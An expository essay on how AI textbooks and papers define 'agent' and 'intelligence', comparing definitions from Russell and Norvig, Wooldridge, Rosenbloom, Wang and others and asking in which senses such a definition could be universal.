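# Defining AI systems as agents that act to reach their objectives, and whether such a definition can be universal

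## What is being defined, and what would make the definition universal?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. Researchers use the term for robots, trading programs and game-playing software, and many extend it to animals, people and companies. Stricter definitions add that an agent acts to reach an objective. Whether such a definition can be universal depends on what kind of definition it is and on which of several things "universal" means.

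A standard definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as" perceiving its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators. A person's sensors include eyes and ears, and their actuators include hands and legs. A program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by writing files, sending packets and displaying output on a screen.

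### A robot vacuum cleaner

Russell and Norvig explain the parts with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The machine is the agent. Its environment is everything outside it that it can sense or affect, which here means the squares and the dirt on them. The machine's sensors detect which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. Its possible actions are to move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One simple rule for it is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

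That rule is a policy, meaning a rule that gives a system's next action, or the probabilities of its next actions, from what it has observed and done so far. Russell and Norvig's own name for it is the agent function, and they picture it as a table with one row for every possible history of observations. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on their book, gives the compact form:

f : P* → A

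Here P* is the set of all sequences of percepts (a percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment) and A is the set of actions. The table is infinite unless someone limits the length of the sequences, but the program that produces it can be a few lines long. *Agents and Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, also makes the rule depend on the system's past commands. This matters only if the system chooses partly at random, because otherwise the earlier percepts determine the earlier commands.

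Russell and Norvig add to this account an objective, the outcome at which a system directs its actions, by defining a rational agent. A rational agent picks whatever action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, a rule for scoring the sequence of states through which the environment passes. A designer normally chooses the measure and can choose badly. For example, a machine that earns points for the amount of dirt it collects can raise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Awarding points for a clean floor instead removes the incentive to do this.

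The same policy can be excellent under one objective and poor under another. Suppose the machine earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, that sucking always works and that clean squares stay clean. Russell and Norvig claim that no policy then has a higher expected score than the simple rule. But if each move loses a point, a machine following that rule keeps moving after both squares are clean and nets one point per step, while a machine standing still would earn two. The objective in this example comes from the designer's scoring rule. Whether the machine has an objective of its own is a harder question that needs separate tests.

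The word "artificial" misleads people because it can suggest "fake." In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Poole and Mackworth separate natural versus artificial from real versus fake. A large ocean wave set off by a bomb is an artificial tsunami and also a real one, whereas a wave in computer graphics is a fake. An artificial agent, in this sense, is an agent that people have made, so the adjective narrows the class of agents without changing the meaning of "agent."

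### The thermostat

The trouble with definitions of this kind is that even a thermostat can meet them. *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter by Wooldridge on software agents, defines an agent as a computer system situated in an environment and able to act autonomously there "in order to meet its design objectives". This is one of the stricter definitions, since it includes an objective. Wooldridge then gives the example of a thermostat whose sensor produces one of two signals, too cold or temperature OK. It has two actions, heating on and heating off, and two rules that connect the signals to the actions. It works without anyone intervening. Its actions can also fail to have the intended effect, as those of more sophisticated agents can. If the door is open, switching on the heating may not warm the room.

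So the thermostat passes. Wooldridge concedes that people are not used to thinking of thermostats as agents, "and certainly not as intelligent agents".

One response to this result is to accept the thermostat as an agent, but not as an intelligent one. Wooldridge requires an intelligent agent to be flexible, meaning that it must respond to changes in good time, take the initiative, and deal with other agents. Poole and Mackworth also count the thermostat as an agent, alongside such things as worms, dogs, companies, and countries, and they treat intelligence as a matter of degree that depends on factors such as learning from experience and weighing long-term consequences. Their section *Agents Situated in Environments* attributes preferences to the thermostat, such as keeping the room pleasant, but grants that it "arguably does not know" them.

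Another way is to tighten the definition. Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, report computer scientist Yoav Shoham's suggestion that people in AI often reserve "agent" for "high-level" systems, which use symbolic representations and perhaps reason explicitly. This condition excludes thermostats and transistors, but it also excludes Rodney Brooks's robots, which could do things impressive by the field's standards without such reasoning. Wooldridge and Jennings reject the condition for that reason. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, because the condition sorts systems by how engineers built them, while the complaint about the thermostat was that it does so little.

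Russell and Norvig treat the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" of what is and is not an agent. They note that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. This approach handles the thermostat, but how much the description helps depends on who is using it. A heating engineer gains nothing from thinking that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while a tenant who has never seen the inside of one may predict its behavior rather well that way.

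### Why the disagreement may or may not matter

Researchers have known about the problem for decades. In *Intelligent agents*, a later version of their survey, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark, made at a workshop on distributed AI, that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agent-based computing in just the way that "what is intelligence?" embarrasses mainstream AI researchers.

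Wooldridge and Jennings argued that differences over terminology hardly matter if many people are building useful applications. But they also warned that if nobody discusses the question, "agent" might become a "noise" term that people abuse and misuse, which would confuse researchers. Both points can be true, because a team that only needs its own software to work can define the word as it likes, but problems arise when a second team applies a result about "agents" to systems the first team never had in mind. Bent returned to the warning in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025).

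To bring some order to the usage, Wooldridge and Jennings described a weak and a stronger notion of agency. The weak notion applies to a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
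- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in goal-directed behaviour, which means that its actions depend on what would bring about an objective.

They called this notion "relatively uncontentious", but it is much more demanding than Russell and Norvig's definition. A simple thermostat has autonomy and reactivity, but it exchanges no messages with other agents and counts as taking the initiative only on a generous reading. The two-square vacuum cleaner, the textbook's example of an agent, also lacks social ability.

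The stronger notion keeps all four properties and adds that someone either builds the system or thinks of it using concepts more usually applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers also included emotions. The phrase "or thinks of it" makes the notion much broader, because almost anything can be described as if it had beliefs, without the work of storing explicit beliefs in a program. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow Shoham's example of a light switch, which we could describe without contradiction as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. This description isn't useful, because we already have a simpler mechanical one.

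Even the stronger notion may require less of an agent than people ordinarily require of a human one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that the conditions for agency common in AI are significantly looser than those in discussions of human behaviour and cognition. Wooldridge plausibly explains why no single set of conditions has been generally accepted. There is a general consensus that autonomy is central, but little agreement beyond that, because in some applications an agent must learn from experience, while in others its designers would rather it did not. On this account, much of the disagreement comes from differences of purpose, so more careful wording would not remove it.

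### Reporting, deciding, improving

Some of the dispute over thermostats comes from confusion about what a definition is for. A lexical definition reports how speakers already use a word, and according to Philosophy Pages, an online philosophy reference, it is correct if it reports that usage accurately. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the *Concise Oxford Dictionary*'s definition of "agent" as "one who, or that which, exerts power or produces an effect". They found it not very helpful, except as a sign that agents have something to do with action.

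A stipulative definition sets what a word will mean in a given text or science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), it need not agree with earlier uses of the word. Wooldridge's definition of an agent as a computer system with design objectives is stipulative, made so that a chapter about agents could begin.

An explication replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves some of the same purposes. Whoever gives one keeps some central uses of the word and decides afresh how to treat the others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap named the procedure and set criteria for doing it well. One can read another proposal by Wooldridge and Jennings as an explication. They suggest that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting behaviour by attributing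 beliefs and desires. The proposal keeps the everyday habit of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, but adds a rule of simplicity that everyday speech lacks and that excludes the light switch.

If nobody calls a thermostat an agent, that is therefore direct evidence of error in a lexical definition that includes thermostats. It is not evidence against a stipulation, though one can still complain that the stipulation is useless or confusing. An explication can also include thermostats, provided that the new concept serves the purposes for which people wanted the old one.

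### Four senses of "universal"

A request for a universal definition of "agent" can mean at least four things. The division below is this report's own.

A definition is *universal in scope* if it applies to every kind of system, including animals, machines, companies and unknown life. It applies to a system if we can use it to decide whether the system qualifies, even if the answer is no. Russell and Norvig aim for this with the word "anything". Wooldridge does not, since his definition begins with "a computer system" and so leaves out dogs and people from the start. Taken literally, it would even leave out many of the thermostats in his own example, which he describes as usually electromechanical.

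A definition is *observer-independent* if it classifies a system the same way whoever describes the system and however they draw its boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency cannot meet this standard, because anyone who calls a system an agent has already made four choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what reference to use for deciding whether the system causes its own actions, what separates meaningful pursuit of a goal from the trivial kind, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The vacuum cleaner shows how the first choice can affect the second. If the boundary includes the wheels and the motor but not the control chip, the system inside it merely carries out commands from its environment. Such a boundary is not far-fetched, since Poole and Mackworth divide an agent into a body and a controller, and treat the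 body and the environment as one when they analyse the controller.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection fairly describes what would be lost if Abel and colleagues were right, but refuting them requires a criterion that works without the four choices. The paper proposes a candidate based on how a system processes information, in which genuine agency arises only in the highest of three ordered classes.

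A definition is *culture-independent* if it uses only concepts that every language and culture has or can express. Definitions of agents rely on concepts such as perceiving, acting, wanting and having a goal. That these concepts feel basic is only weak evidence that they are universal. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that most people would find the sentence "Janine took her umbrella because she believed it was going to rain" entirely clear, but they had English readers in mind.

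A definition is *generally accepted* if everyone who uses the word uses it in the same sense. This is a fact about speakers that one could establish without examining any agents. Wooldridge and Jennings deny only this one of the four when they write that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition".

A definition can have one of these properties and lack another. Russell and Norvig's is universal in scope, or close to it, because one can ask of anything whether it can be viewed as sensing and acting. But the words "can be viewed as" make the definition depend on an observer, at least in practice. Russell and Norvig leave the analyst to judge whether to view a calculator as an agent, and two analysts with different purposes may judge differently. Even if every researcher adopted the wording, making it generally accepted, the two analysts could still disagree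 about the calculator.

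## How is the definition built from earlier concepts?

One way to reduce disagreements like the one about the calculator is to also define "perceiving" and "acting", along with the words used to define them. These definitions form a chain in which each uses only terms already defined.

The ancient model is Euclid's *Elements*, a geometry textbook written around 300 BC. Euclid defines a square as a four-sided figure with equal sides and right angles, a figure as what one or more boundaries contain, and a boundary as the extremity of something. A reader who does not know the word "square" can trace it back through simpler words, although Euclid never defines "extremity". The philosopher Baruch Spinoza built his *Ethics* (1677) the same way. He defines substance and attribute first, then God as a substance with infinite attributes.

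The computer scientist Rosenbloom (2023) applies the method to agents and intelligence in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* ("explorting" combines exploring and exploiting). He cites Spinoza and the Roman poet Lucretius as forerunners. His chain of definitions is less formal than Euclid's, with no theorems or proofs. He cares less about whether each definition is exactly right than about whether together they give a coherent framework for natural and artificial intelligence.

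In the first chapter of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, computer scientist Pei Wang gives a reason for starting with more basic concepts. To distinguish intelligent systems from other systems, we first need a wider concept that covers both and a vocabulary that can describe both. Wang's wider concept is "information system". His second chapter, *Intelligent System*, then defines intelligence as an information system's ability to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources.

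### Two requirements on a definition

Logicians traditionally ask two things of a definition. Eliminability means that we can always replace the new term by its definition. Conservativeness means that the definition proves nothing new about the old terms. If T is a theory in the old vocabulary and D is the definition, the requirements are:

- eliminability: for every sentence φ that contains the new term, there is a sentence ψ in the old vocabulary such that T and D together prove "φ if and only if ψ";
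- conservativeness: if T and D together prove a sentence in the old vocabulary, then T proves it without D.

Suppose we define an agent as a system with a goal. We can then rewrite "every agent has a sensor" as "every system with a goal has a sensor". We cannot tell from the definition whether this is true, and we should not be able to, because that depends on facts about systems.

A definition can easily violate conservativeness by accident. Suppose someone defines a system's objective as the one state in which it comes to rest. This implies that every system has exactly one resting state, but a light switch has two. A conservative definition cannot introduce false consequences of this kind, so an author can stipulate one without offering evidence.

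### From object to intelligence

These are the main links in Rosenbloom's chain, lightly reworded:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Object | a distinct something, which need not be physical |
| Mechanism | a combination of structures and processes |
| System | an object that includes one or more mechanisms |
| Animate | a system capable of external action |
| Sensation | information that becomes available to a system (information is what reduces uncertainty) |
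| Sensate | a system capable of processing sensations |
| Being | a system that is both animate and sensate |
| Brain | a system that controls a being |
| Mind | a functional system that a brain implements |
| Cognitive being | a being with a mind |
| Goal | something desired |
| Agent | a goal-oriented cognitive being |
| Rational agent | an agent that chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals |
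| Immediate intelligence | what the mind of a rational agent yields |

Immediate intelligence is the lowest of Rosenbloom's three levels. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a whole lifetime, and full-spectrum intelligence also adds capabilities such as self-awareness, language and collaboration.

Rosenbloom defines "agent" late in this chain. Russell and Norvig use the word for anything that senses and acts, which is roughly what Rosenbloom calls a being. A thermostat is a being because it processes information about temperature and switches the heating. Whether it is also an agent depends on whether it has a mind and a goal. These requirements are looser than they first seem, because Rosenbloom counts any system that controls a being as a brain and allows an agent's goals to be implicit.

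To see what "agent" means in this chain, we can replace each term by its definition, working backwards:

1. An agent is a goal-oriented cognitive being.
2. That is, it is a being that has a mind and is oriented toward something desired.
3. That is, it is a system that can act externally and process sensations, that has a mind, and that is oriented toward something desired.
4. That is, it is a system that can act externally and process information that becomes available to it. A second system controls it and implements a functional system, its mind. And it is oriented toward something desired.
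5. That is, it is a distinct something that includes a combination of structures and processes, with all the abilities in step 4, and it is oriented toward something desired.

"Something desired" stays unchanged at every step because Rosenbloom has no earlier definition of "desired". He has none for "structure", "process", "control" or "uncertainty" either, but other fields can help define some of those terms. Engineers have exact notions of control, and information theorists calculate uncertainty from probabilities without assuming that anyone feels uncertain.

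"Desired" is harder, because the definition doesn't specify who does the desiring. If the agent does it, we need to know what it takes for a system to desire something, which is much of what we wanted a definition of "agent" to explain. If a designer's desire is enough, the thermostat has a goal because its manufacturer wants warm rooms. Rosenbloom's commentary on "goal" covers states to reach, norms to respect, rewards to maximize and missions to accomplish, but doesn't explain what makes any of them desired.

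Explaining desire, and therefore goals, through feelings would reverse the order of Rosenbloom's definitions. He defines a feeling thirty definitions after "goal", as a sensation that "truly matters" to the system that has it. This explanation would also make it uncertain whether any machine has a goal, because he finds it unclear how feelings might apply to artificial beings.

One of Rosenbloom's comments also shows the problem that conservativeness prevents. He assumes that all natural beings, meaning those that have evolved and develop, are agents. But having evolved and developing don't imply having a mind or a goal. If the assumption were part of the definition of "agent", the definition would therefore imply something new about organisms, such as that a young sunflower that turns to follow the sun has a mind and a brain to implement it. Rosenbloom rightly keeps the assumption in his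 commentary, because a botanist could reasonably dispute it.

### A concept created "more or less arbitrarily"

*Intelligent Systems*, an unsigned teaching text, builds its definition from a chain of concepts that starts with matter and energy. Walter Fritz probably wrote it, since its vocabulary of situations, communications and response rules matches what a Finnish master's thesis in philosophy, *Maailmankatsomusten rakentaminen ja arviointi sekä älykkäät systeemit -maailmankatsomus* (Virtala, 2009), takes from his 2007 book *Intelligent Systems and Their Societies*. Fritz had already written about the idea in *The inteligent system* (1984), which appeared in a newsletter for AI researchers. *The autonomous intelligent system* (Blanqué, Rama and colleagues, 1989), which he wrote with five others, described an autonomous intelligent being as a "total system".

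According to the teaching text, an intelligent system must meet four conditions:

- it is a system;
- it learns during its existence which action, in each situation, lets it reach its objectives;
- it acts continually, both mentally and externally, and in this way reaches its objectives more often than pure chance would;
- it consumes energy, which it uses for its internal processes and its actions.

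The comparison with chance might also be used to test whether a system has an objective, but here it is only one of four conditions.

A system, in this text, is a part of the universe with a limited extension in space and time, whose parts correlate more strongly with one another than with the environment. Rosenbloom starts more broadly, since his objects need not be physical. A situation is an abstracted summary of the communications that the system's senses receive, and a communication is an interchange of matter or energy. Virtala reports that Fritz defines an objective as a certain situation toward which the system strives. We can therefore trace "objective" back to situations, senses, matter and energy, but these concepts do not define "strives".

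If a situation is a summary of what the senses receive, the objective is a state of the system's own picture of the world. A vacuum cleaner with tape over its dirt sensor could then reach its objective while the floor was still filthy. But it would fail by Russell and Norvig's performance measure, which scores states of the environment.

The author acknowledges creating the concept "more or less arbitrarily" and regards the definition as useful but neither true nor false. The author also warns against taking even the earlier discussion of intelligence as a justification for it. The author defends the concept on the grounds that it helped in building artificial systems, seems to explain some of what happens in natural systems and in societies, and helps clarify some philosophical questions.

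In one passage, the author makes a stronger claim, asking readers to imagine removing any one of the conditions and expecting them to conclude that all are necessary because an intelligent system could not function if any were missing. If the claim is about functioning, a thermostat is a counterexample, because it keeps a room at the right temperature without learning anything. If the claim is only that a system without learning is not an "intelligent system", it is true, but only because the author defines the term that way.

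The text contains no argument that its concepts should be universal, and its account of how a system forms concepts gives some reason to expect they would not be. An intelligent system stores sense impressions as elementary concepts and builds others by combining and abstracting from them. Its few senses never capture an object itself. Two systems with different senses and histories could therefore form different concepts.

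Virtala argues for general definitions on practical grounds. Known agents have limited intellectual capacity, and a more general definition saves them effort because they can use the concept more often. He also wants definitions to use only words that have already been defined, so that inferences from them are exact and the concepts form one system. The practical argument is a good reason to prefer a definition universal in scope, provided it stays informative, but it does not show that every observer or culture would arrive at the same concepts.

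### Starting lower and starting higher

Rosenbloom's chain begins with "a distinct something", but he gives no test for telling one thing from two. Biehl (2018) starts with this problem in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. He defines agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, a working definition he takes from a 2009 review by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. In the review, an agent must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interactions with its environment, and regulate that activity according to norms.

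Biehl looks for such entities in a multivariate Markov chain, a toy universe of variables whose values at each step depend, with certain probabilities, on their values at the previous step. One example is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The laws are basically the same everywhere and contain no reference to agents, so an agent has to be some pattern in the values.

His proposal is that a pattern is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To measure this, he divides a pattern x into blocks and compares the probability of the whole with the product of the probabilities of the blocks:

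SLI(x) = log [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ)) ]

SLI stands for specific local integration, and x₁ to xₙ are the blocks. Biehl then takes the lowest SLI over all ways of dividing the pattern into blocks, and the pattern counts as an entity if this value is positive. Suppose two cells always match and each is on half the time. The pattern "both on" has a probability of 1/2, while the product of the two cells' separate probabilities is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so its logarithm is positive and the pattern is an entity. If the cells were independent, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm zero, so the pattern would not be an entity.

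The patterns can extend over time as well as space. This matters in the Game of Life, a well-known grid of this kind, where small shapes called gliders travel across the cells and sometimes collide. If we picked out shapes only one moment at a time, we could not tell which glider, if any, had survived a collision.

Biehl notes that soap bubbles are entities too, so being an entity is not enough to make something an agent. He then formally defines action and perception. His definition of an agent remains incomplete because he leaves the pursuit of goals outside the thesis, even though he regards it as a defining feature of agents. His starting point is far more exact than Rosenbloom's, but the calculations it requires are infeasible for large systems without approximation.

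*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper about AI assistants that decide for themselves when to act, sets a much higher minimum for being an agent. It requires five elements, each present at least in part: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and "affective-conative inference", which means weighing what matters here and now and why. Above that minimum, agency is a matter of degree.

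Ferreira defines intent formally, starting with a set D of possible desires, goals, norms, tasks and conditions to maintain. The system's intentions are the subset I ⊆ D to which it is committed. Each intention has a target, a priority, a condition for remaining in force, a condition for ending, and a set of permitted kinds of behavior. The notation shows what an intention consists of, but Ferreira takes desires and goals as given and does not define "committed" in simpler terms.

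The definition also appears circular, because what matters to the system depends on its intentions, while the strength of each intention depends on what matters. Ferreira denies that this is circular, since the two calculations happen in order. Intentions carried over from the previous step affect the judgment of what matters, and that judgment then determines the current strength of each intention. This reply is sound, since a thermostat and a room's temperature also affect each other and both can still be defined. But the first set of intentions has no previous step, and the definition doesn't explain what made those the system's intentions.

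Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, divides an agent into four parts, written (G, Π, M, E). G specifies the agent's goal, Π generates courses of action while the system runs, M is memory that persists across interactions, and E is the set of available actions and observations. Foster describes this as a conceptual decomposition rather than a formal model, and deliberately leaves open what it takes to satisfy a goal. G defines what "the agent is trying to achieve", so the definition of an agent uses the word "agent". Replacing that word with "system" removes the circularity, but the definition still relies on the word "trying".

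Requiring Π makes this definition restrictive. It excludes a robot that follows a preset path and a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a specified state by applying fixed corrections. The same reasoning excludes the thermostat and the two-square vacuum cleaner. A language model without memory is not an agent either, because it has no M and pursues no goal from one interaction to the next.

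However, it is hard to distinguish generating a policy from merely executing one. As Foster grants, a foundation model (a large neural network trained on broad data) is a fixed function when it runs. In principle, we could write out a policy table for a system built around one, just as we could for the vacuum cleaner. Foster answers that nobody had to give the system a complete model of its task in advance, and that the difference is a matter of degree, with agents at the far end of a continuum. This difference matters to the engineers who must check such systems before deployment, but Foster does not say where on the continuum agents begin.

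| Construction | Where it starts | What it leaves undefined at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenbloom | a distinct something | what makes a thing "desired" |
| *Intelligent Systems* | matter and energy in a part of the universe | striving toward a situation |
| Biehl | variables and their probabilities | pursuing a goal |
| Ferreira | possible desires, goals, norms and tasks | desire and commitment |
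| Foster | a computational entity | trying, and satisfying a goal |

The five constructions have very different starting points, but each leaves wanting or trying undefined. This would matter less if all languages turned out to share the concept "want", which is a question for linguists.

### Why every chain stops or goes round

Some gap was unavoidable, because a finite vocabulary without circular definitions must contain at least one primitive term, which the definitions use but do not define. Suppose instead that each of the vocabulary's n terms has a definition that uses other terms in the vocabulary. If we start at any term and keep moving to a term in the current term's definition, then after n moves we must have met some term twice, so its definition depends on itself. An ordinary dictionary tries to define every word, so some of its definitions must be circular, but this is harmless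 for readers who already know enough of the words.

In *Agents*, the computer scientist John Sowa shows how quickly a definition of "agent" can become circular. He starts from the definition of an agent as an animate entity that can do something on purpose. But a purpose is an agent's intention, and doing something means that an agent causes a process for some purpose. Sowa considers such circularity inevitable for the primitive terms of any theory, but he argues that laws or axioms can fix the terms' meanings together by stating how they relate to one another.

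Sowa's example is Newton's F = ma. We can read the equation as defining force through mass and acceleration, or mass through force and acceleration. Newton assumed that we could define acceleration from distances and durations alone, without mentioning mass. Einstein's theory removed that independence, because in it mass affects the geometry of space and time.

Newton's other laws show how the terms in F = ma can determine one another. When two bodies push on each other, the forces are equal and opposite. If the first accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and the second at 3 in the opposite direction, then m₁ × 1 = m₂ × 3, so the first has three times the mass of the second. Once we choose one body as the unit of mass, we can find the other masses by measuring accelerations, and then calculate the forces from F = ma.

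But these laws also imply that the two accelerations will have the same ratio whether the bodies collide or pull on a spring between them. An experiment could refute this claim, which is about accelerations alone and does not follow from the meaning of "acceleration". The laws therefore fail conservativeness, which a definition must satisfy. Anyone who fixes primitives by axioms has to defend the axioms as claims about the world rather than as stipulations.

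A similar axiom for agents might be that a system does whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. This axiom connects desire, belief and action much more loosely than Newton's laws connect force and mass. When the vacuum cleaner moves to square B, it may want clean squares and believe that B is dirty, or it may just want to be in B. Further observations can rule out some combinations, but almost any desire can fit the observed behavior if it is paired with a strange enough belief.

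Logic also sets a limit, which the logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". If axioms allow only one interpretation of a term once the other terms are interpreted, they already imply an explicit definition of that term. So first-order axioms about desire would either make "desire" definable in the remaining terms or leave its meaning partly open.

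Sowa suggests building a definition on Aristotle's hierarchy of the functions of living things, which includes perception, desire and thought. For a software agent, the equivalent of appetite would be a built-in preference for certain kinds of states. But a formal version would need axioms for all the most general concepts, which he calls, quoting the philosopher Charles Peirce, a "labor for generations of analysts, not for one".

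### How an early choice decides later verdicts

Later terms depend on earlier ones, so an early choice can settle cases that its author did not have in mind. Rosenbloom defines an artificial being as one that a natural being has created rather than given birth to. A machine that other machines design and assemble would not be an artificial being, because no natural being created it, at least not directly. It would not be a natural being either, because it has not evolved.

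The same problem affects other definitions that use the word "artificial". Rosenbloom defines a bot as an artificial situated agent (an agent that can behave appropriately within the limits of its environment), a robot as a physical bot, and machine learning as learning by an artificial being. Read strictly, these definitions imply that a machine built by robots is not a robot, and that nothing it does is machine learning.

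Rosenbloom anticipates the problem and later extends the term to beings that artificial beings create. The extended definition uses the term it defines, but the circularity is harmless because we can remove it by saying that a being is artificial if a finite series of acts of creation leads from a natural being to it.

Creatures that evolve inside a computer simulation would be harder to classify. If one senses, acts, has evolved and develops, it meets the definition of a natural being, even though a programmer set up the simulation. Under Rosenbloom's assumption about natural beings, it is then an agent with at least implicit goals. The assumption doesn't cover a handwritten program that behaves identically, so we would have to establish separately that the program has a mind and a goal.

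## Why do such definitions fix a meaning instead of reporting ordinary usage?

Ordinary speakers have no settled opinion on whether words such as "agent", "goal" and "intelligent" apply to a creature that evolves inside a simulation, or to a handwritten program that behaves just like it. They learned these words from people and animals, which sense, want, feel and live. Machines can have some of these features without the others, and past usage doesn't show which features the words depended on. A lexical definition could only record that speakers are unsure, so anyone who needs a definite answer has to decide what the word will mean.

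Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the choice of definition matters because it influences the path of research. Wang accepts that AI has a fairly clear dictionary definition, which is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal reviewer can use it to judge whether a paper belongs in the journal, but a research team that adopted it as an aim would have to pursue many incompatible things at once. The team therefore needs a stipulative definition, which Wang calls a working definition.

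Reports of usage also record only what a word has meant so far. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a reply to Wang, Rapaport (2020) gives the example of atoms, which people originally thought were indivisible. A lexical definition from that time would have included indivisibility. Physicists who felt bound by it would have had to deny that the things they later split were atoms.

### Ten definitions and a payroll program

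Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of "agent" and suspected that each "grew directly out of the set of examples" its author had in mind. The definitions fit this suspicion fairly well. Michael Coen, who was building a development environment for software agents, defined them as programs that hold dialogs, negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information. IBM, in a paper on its strategy for such software, required an intelligent agent to carry out operations on behalf of a user or another program. Brustoloni required agents to act in the real world, which Franklin and Graesser read as excluding all software, so nothing could meet both his definition and Coen's.

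Franklin and Graesser tested several of the definitions on a payroll program. If the program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, it senses and acts, and so does every other program. Russell and Norvig's definition therefore makes every program an agent unless someone restricts what counts as sensing, acting or an environment. IBM's definition requires "some degree of independence", and Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month would have it.

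They then built their own definition, admitting that it too came from examples. They looked for what people, most other animals, some mobile robots, software agents and simulated creatures have in common. They concluded that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. The agenda may come from evolution or a designer. A payroll program does not qualify because its output would not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again. A spell checker that corrects words as someone types might qualify.

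However, a payroll program can also meet Franklin and Graesser's definition. Suppose one runs continuously all year, pays the staff each month, and records the tax deducted so far, which it reads the following month. It acts over time, affects its own later input, and has an agenda given to it by its designer. Franklin and Graesser expected cases like this because they believed that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries. They also accepted that a thermostat meets their definition, and thought the class of agents too large to be useful without further properties, such as learning or moving between machines.

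"Intelligence" has attracted even more definitions. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a list of 71, taken from reference works, psychologists and other AI researchers, and a later survey that Wang cites found hundreds. These counts overstate the disagreement, since two authors can describe the same concept in different words. Legg and Hutter found enough in common to combine their list into one definition, which they also expressed as a formula. But even a definition based on a survey requires someone to choose which common features to keep.

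### Carnap's four criteria

Explication offers a way to make that decision without making it arbitrarily. *Working Definition*, a page in Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence*, quotes the requirements that Carnap set out in 1950, when he was trying to establish what "probability" should mean in science. In simpler words, they are:

- similarity: we can use the new concept in most cases where people have used the old one, although considerable differences are acceptable;
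- exactness: the rules for using the new concept are exact and connect it to other scientific concepts;
- fruitfulness: the new concept helps us to formulate many general statements, such as laws of nature or theorems;
- simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap illustrated his requirements with the word "fish". In everyday use it once covered almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because it let them state many more generalizations about the animals it covered. They did not discover that earlier speakers had been wrong about what "fish" meant. The new concept is less similar to the everyday one but more fruitful, and Carnap's first requirement permits that difference.

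Wang also points out that the requirements often conflict. Everyday words are hard to define, so a more exact definition usually departs further from ordinary usage. And a theory that used words just as people ordinarily do would be too uncertain to be fruitful. Carnap gave a fixed rank only to simplicity, which he put below the other requirements.

Carnap also wanted authors to make clear which everyday sense of a word they were replacing before offering a replacement. Franklin and Graesser did this for "agent". They found that the word commonly means either someone who acts or someone who acts in another's place with permission, as an estate agent does. They chose the first, broader sense because anyone who acts for another person also acts.

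### Wang's definition of intelligence

Wang applies the four criteria to "intelligence". To meet the similarity criterion, the definition must apply to a normal human being, because otherwise it would be about something else. But it must not depend on features peculiar to humans, or it would exclude animals, groups and extraterrestrials from the start. It should also exclude ordinary sorting programs, which most people do not consider intelligent. It can ignore advertisers' use of "intelligent" to mean "better". To meet the exactness criterion, it must avoid vague words such as "mind" and "thinking" unless whoever writes the definition defines them first.

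Carnap considered a concept fruitful if it helped scientists state general laws, whereas for Wang a fruitful concept is mainly one that helps researchers decide what to build. A definition might guide an engineering project very well without leading to any law about intelligent systems.

Wang compares existing definitions by representing a human or a computer as three sequences: its percepts (P), internal states (S) and actions (A). Each approach to AI is then a view about how the computer should resemble the human.

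| Approach | What must resemble the human case | Main difficulty, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P, S and A | it ties intelligence to the human brain |
| Behavior | P and A | it excludes minds with a different body or history |
| Capability | the solutions to particular problems | it is unclear which problems require intelligence |
| Function | how the system gets from problem to solution, for each function such as learning or planning | the field splits into parts that do not fit together |
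| Principle | how the system's whole history of percepts leads to its actions | many researchers doubt that a neat principle exists |

If we define intelligence as the capability to solve problems that only humans can solve, we get the odd result that a problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as a computer solves it.

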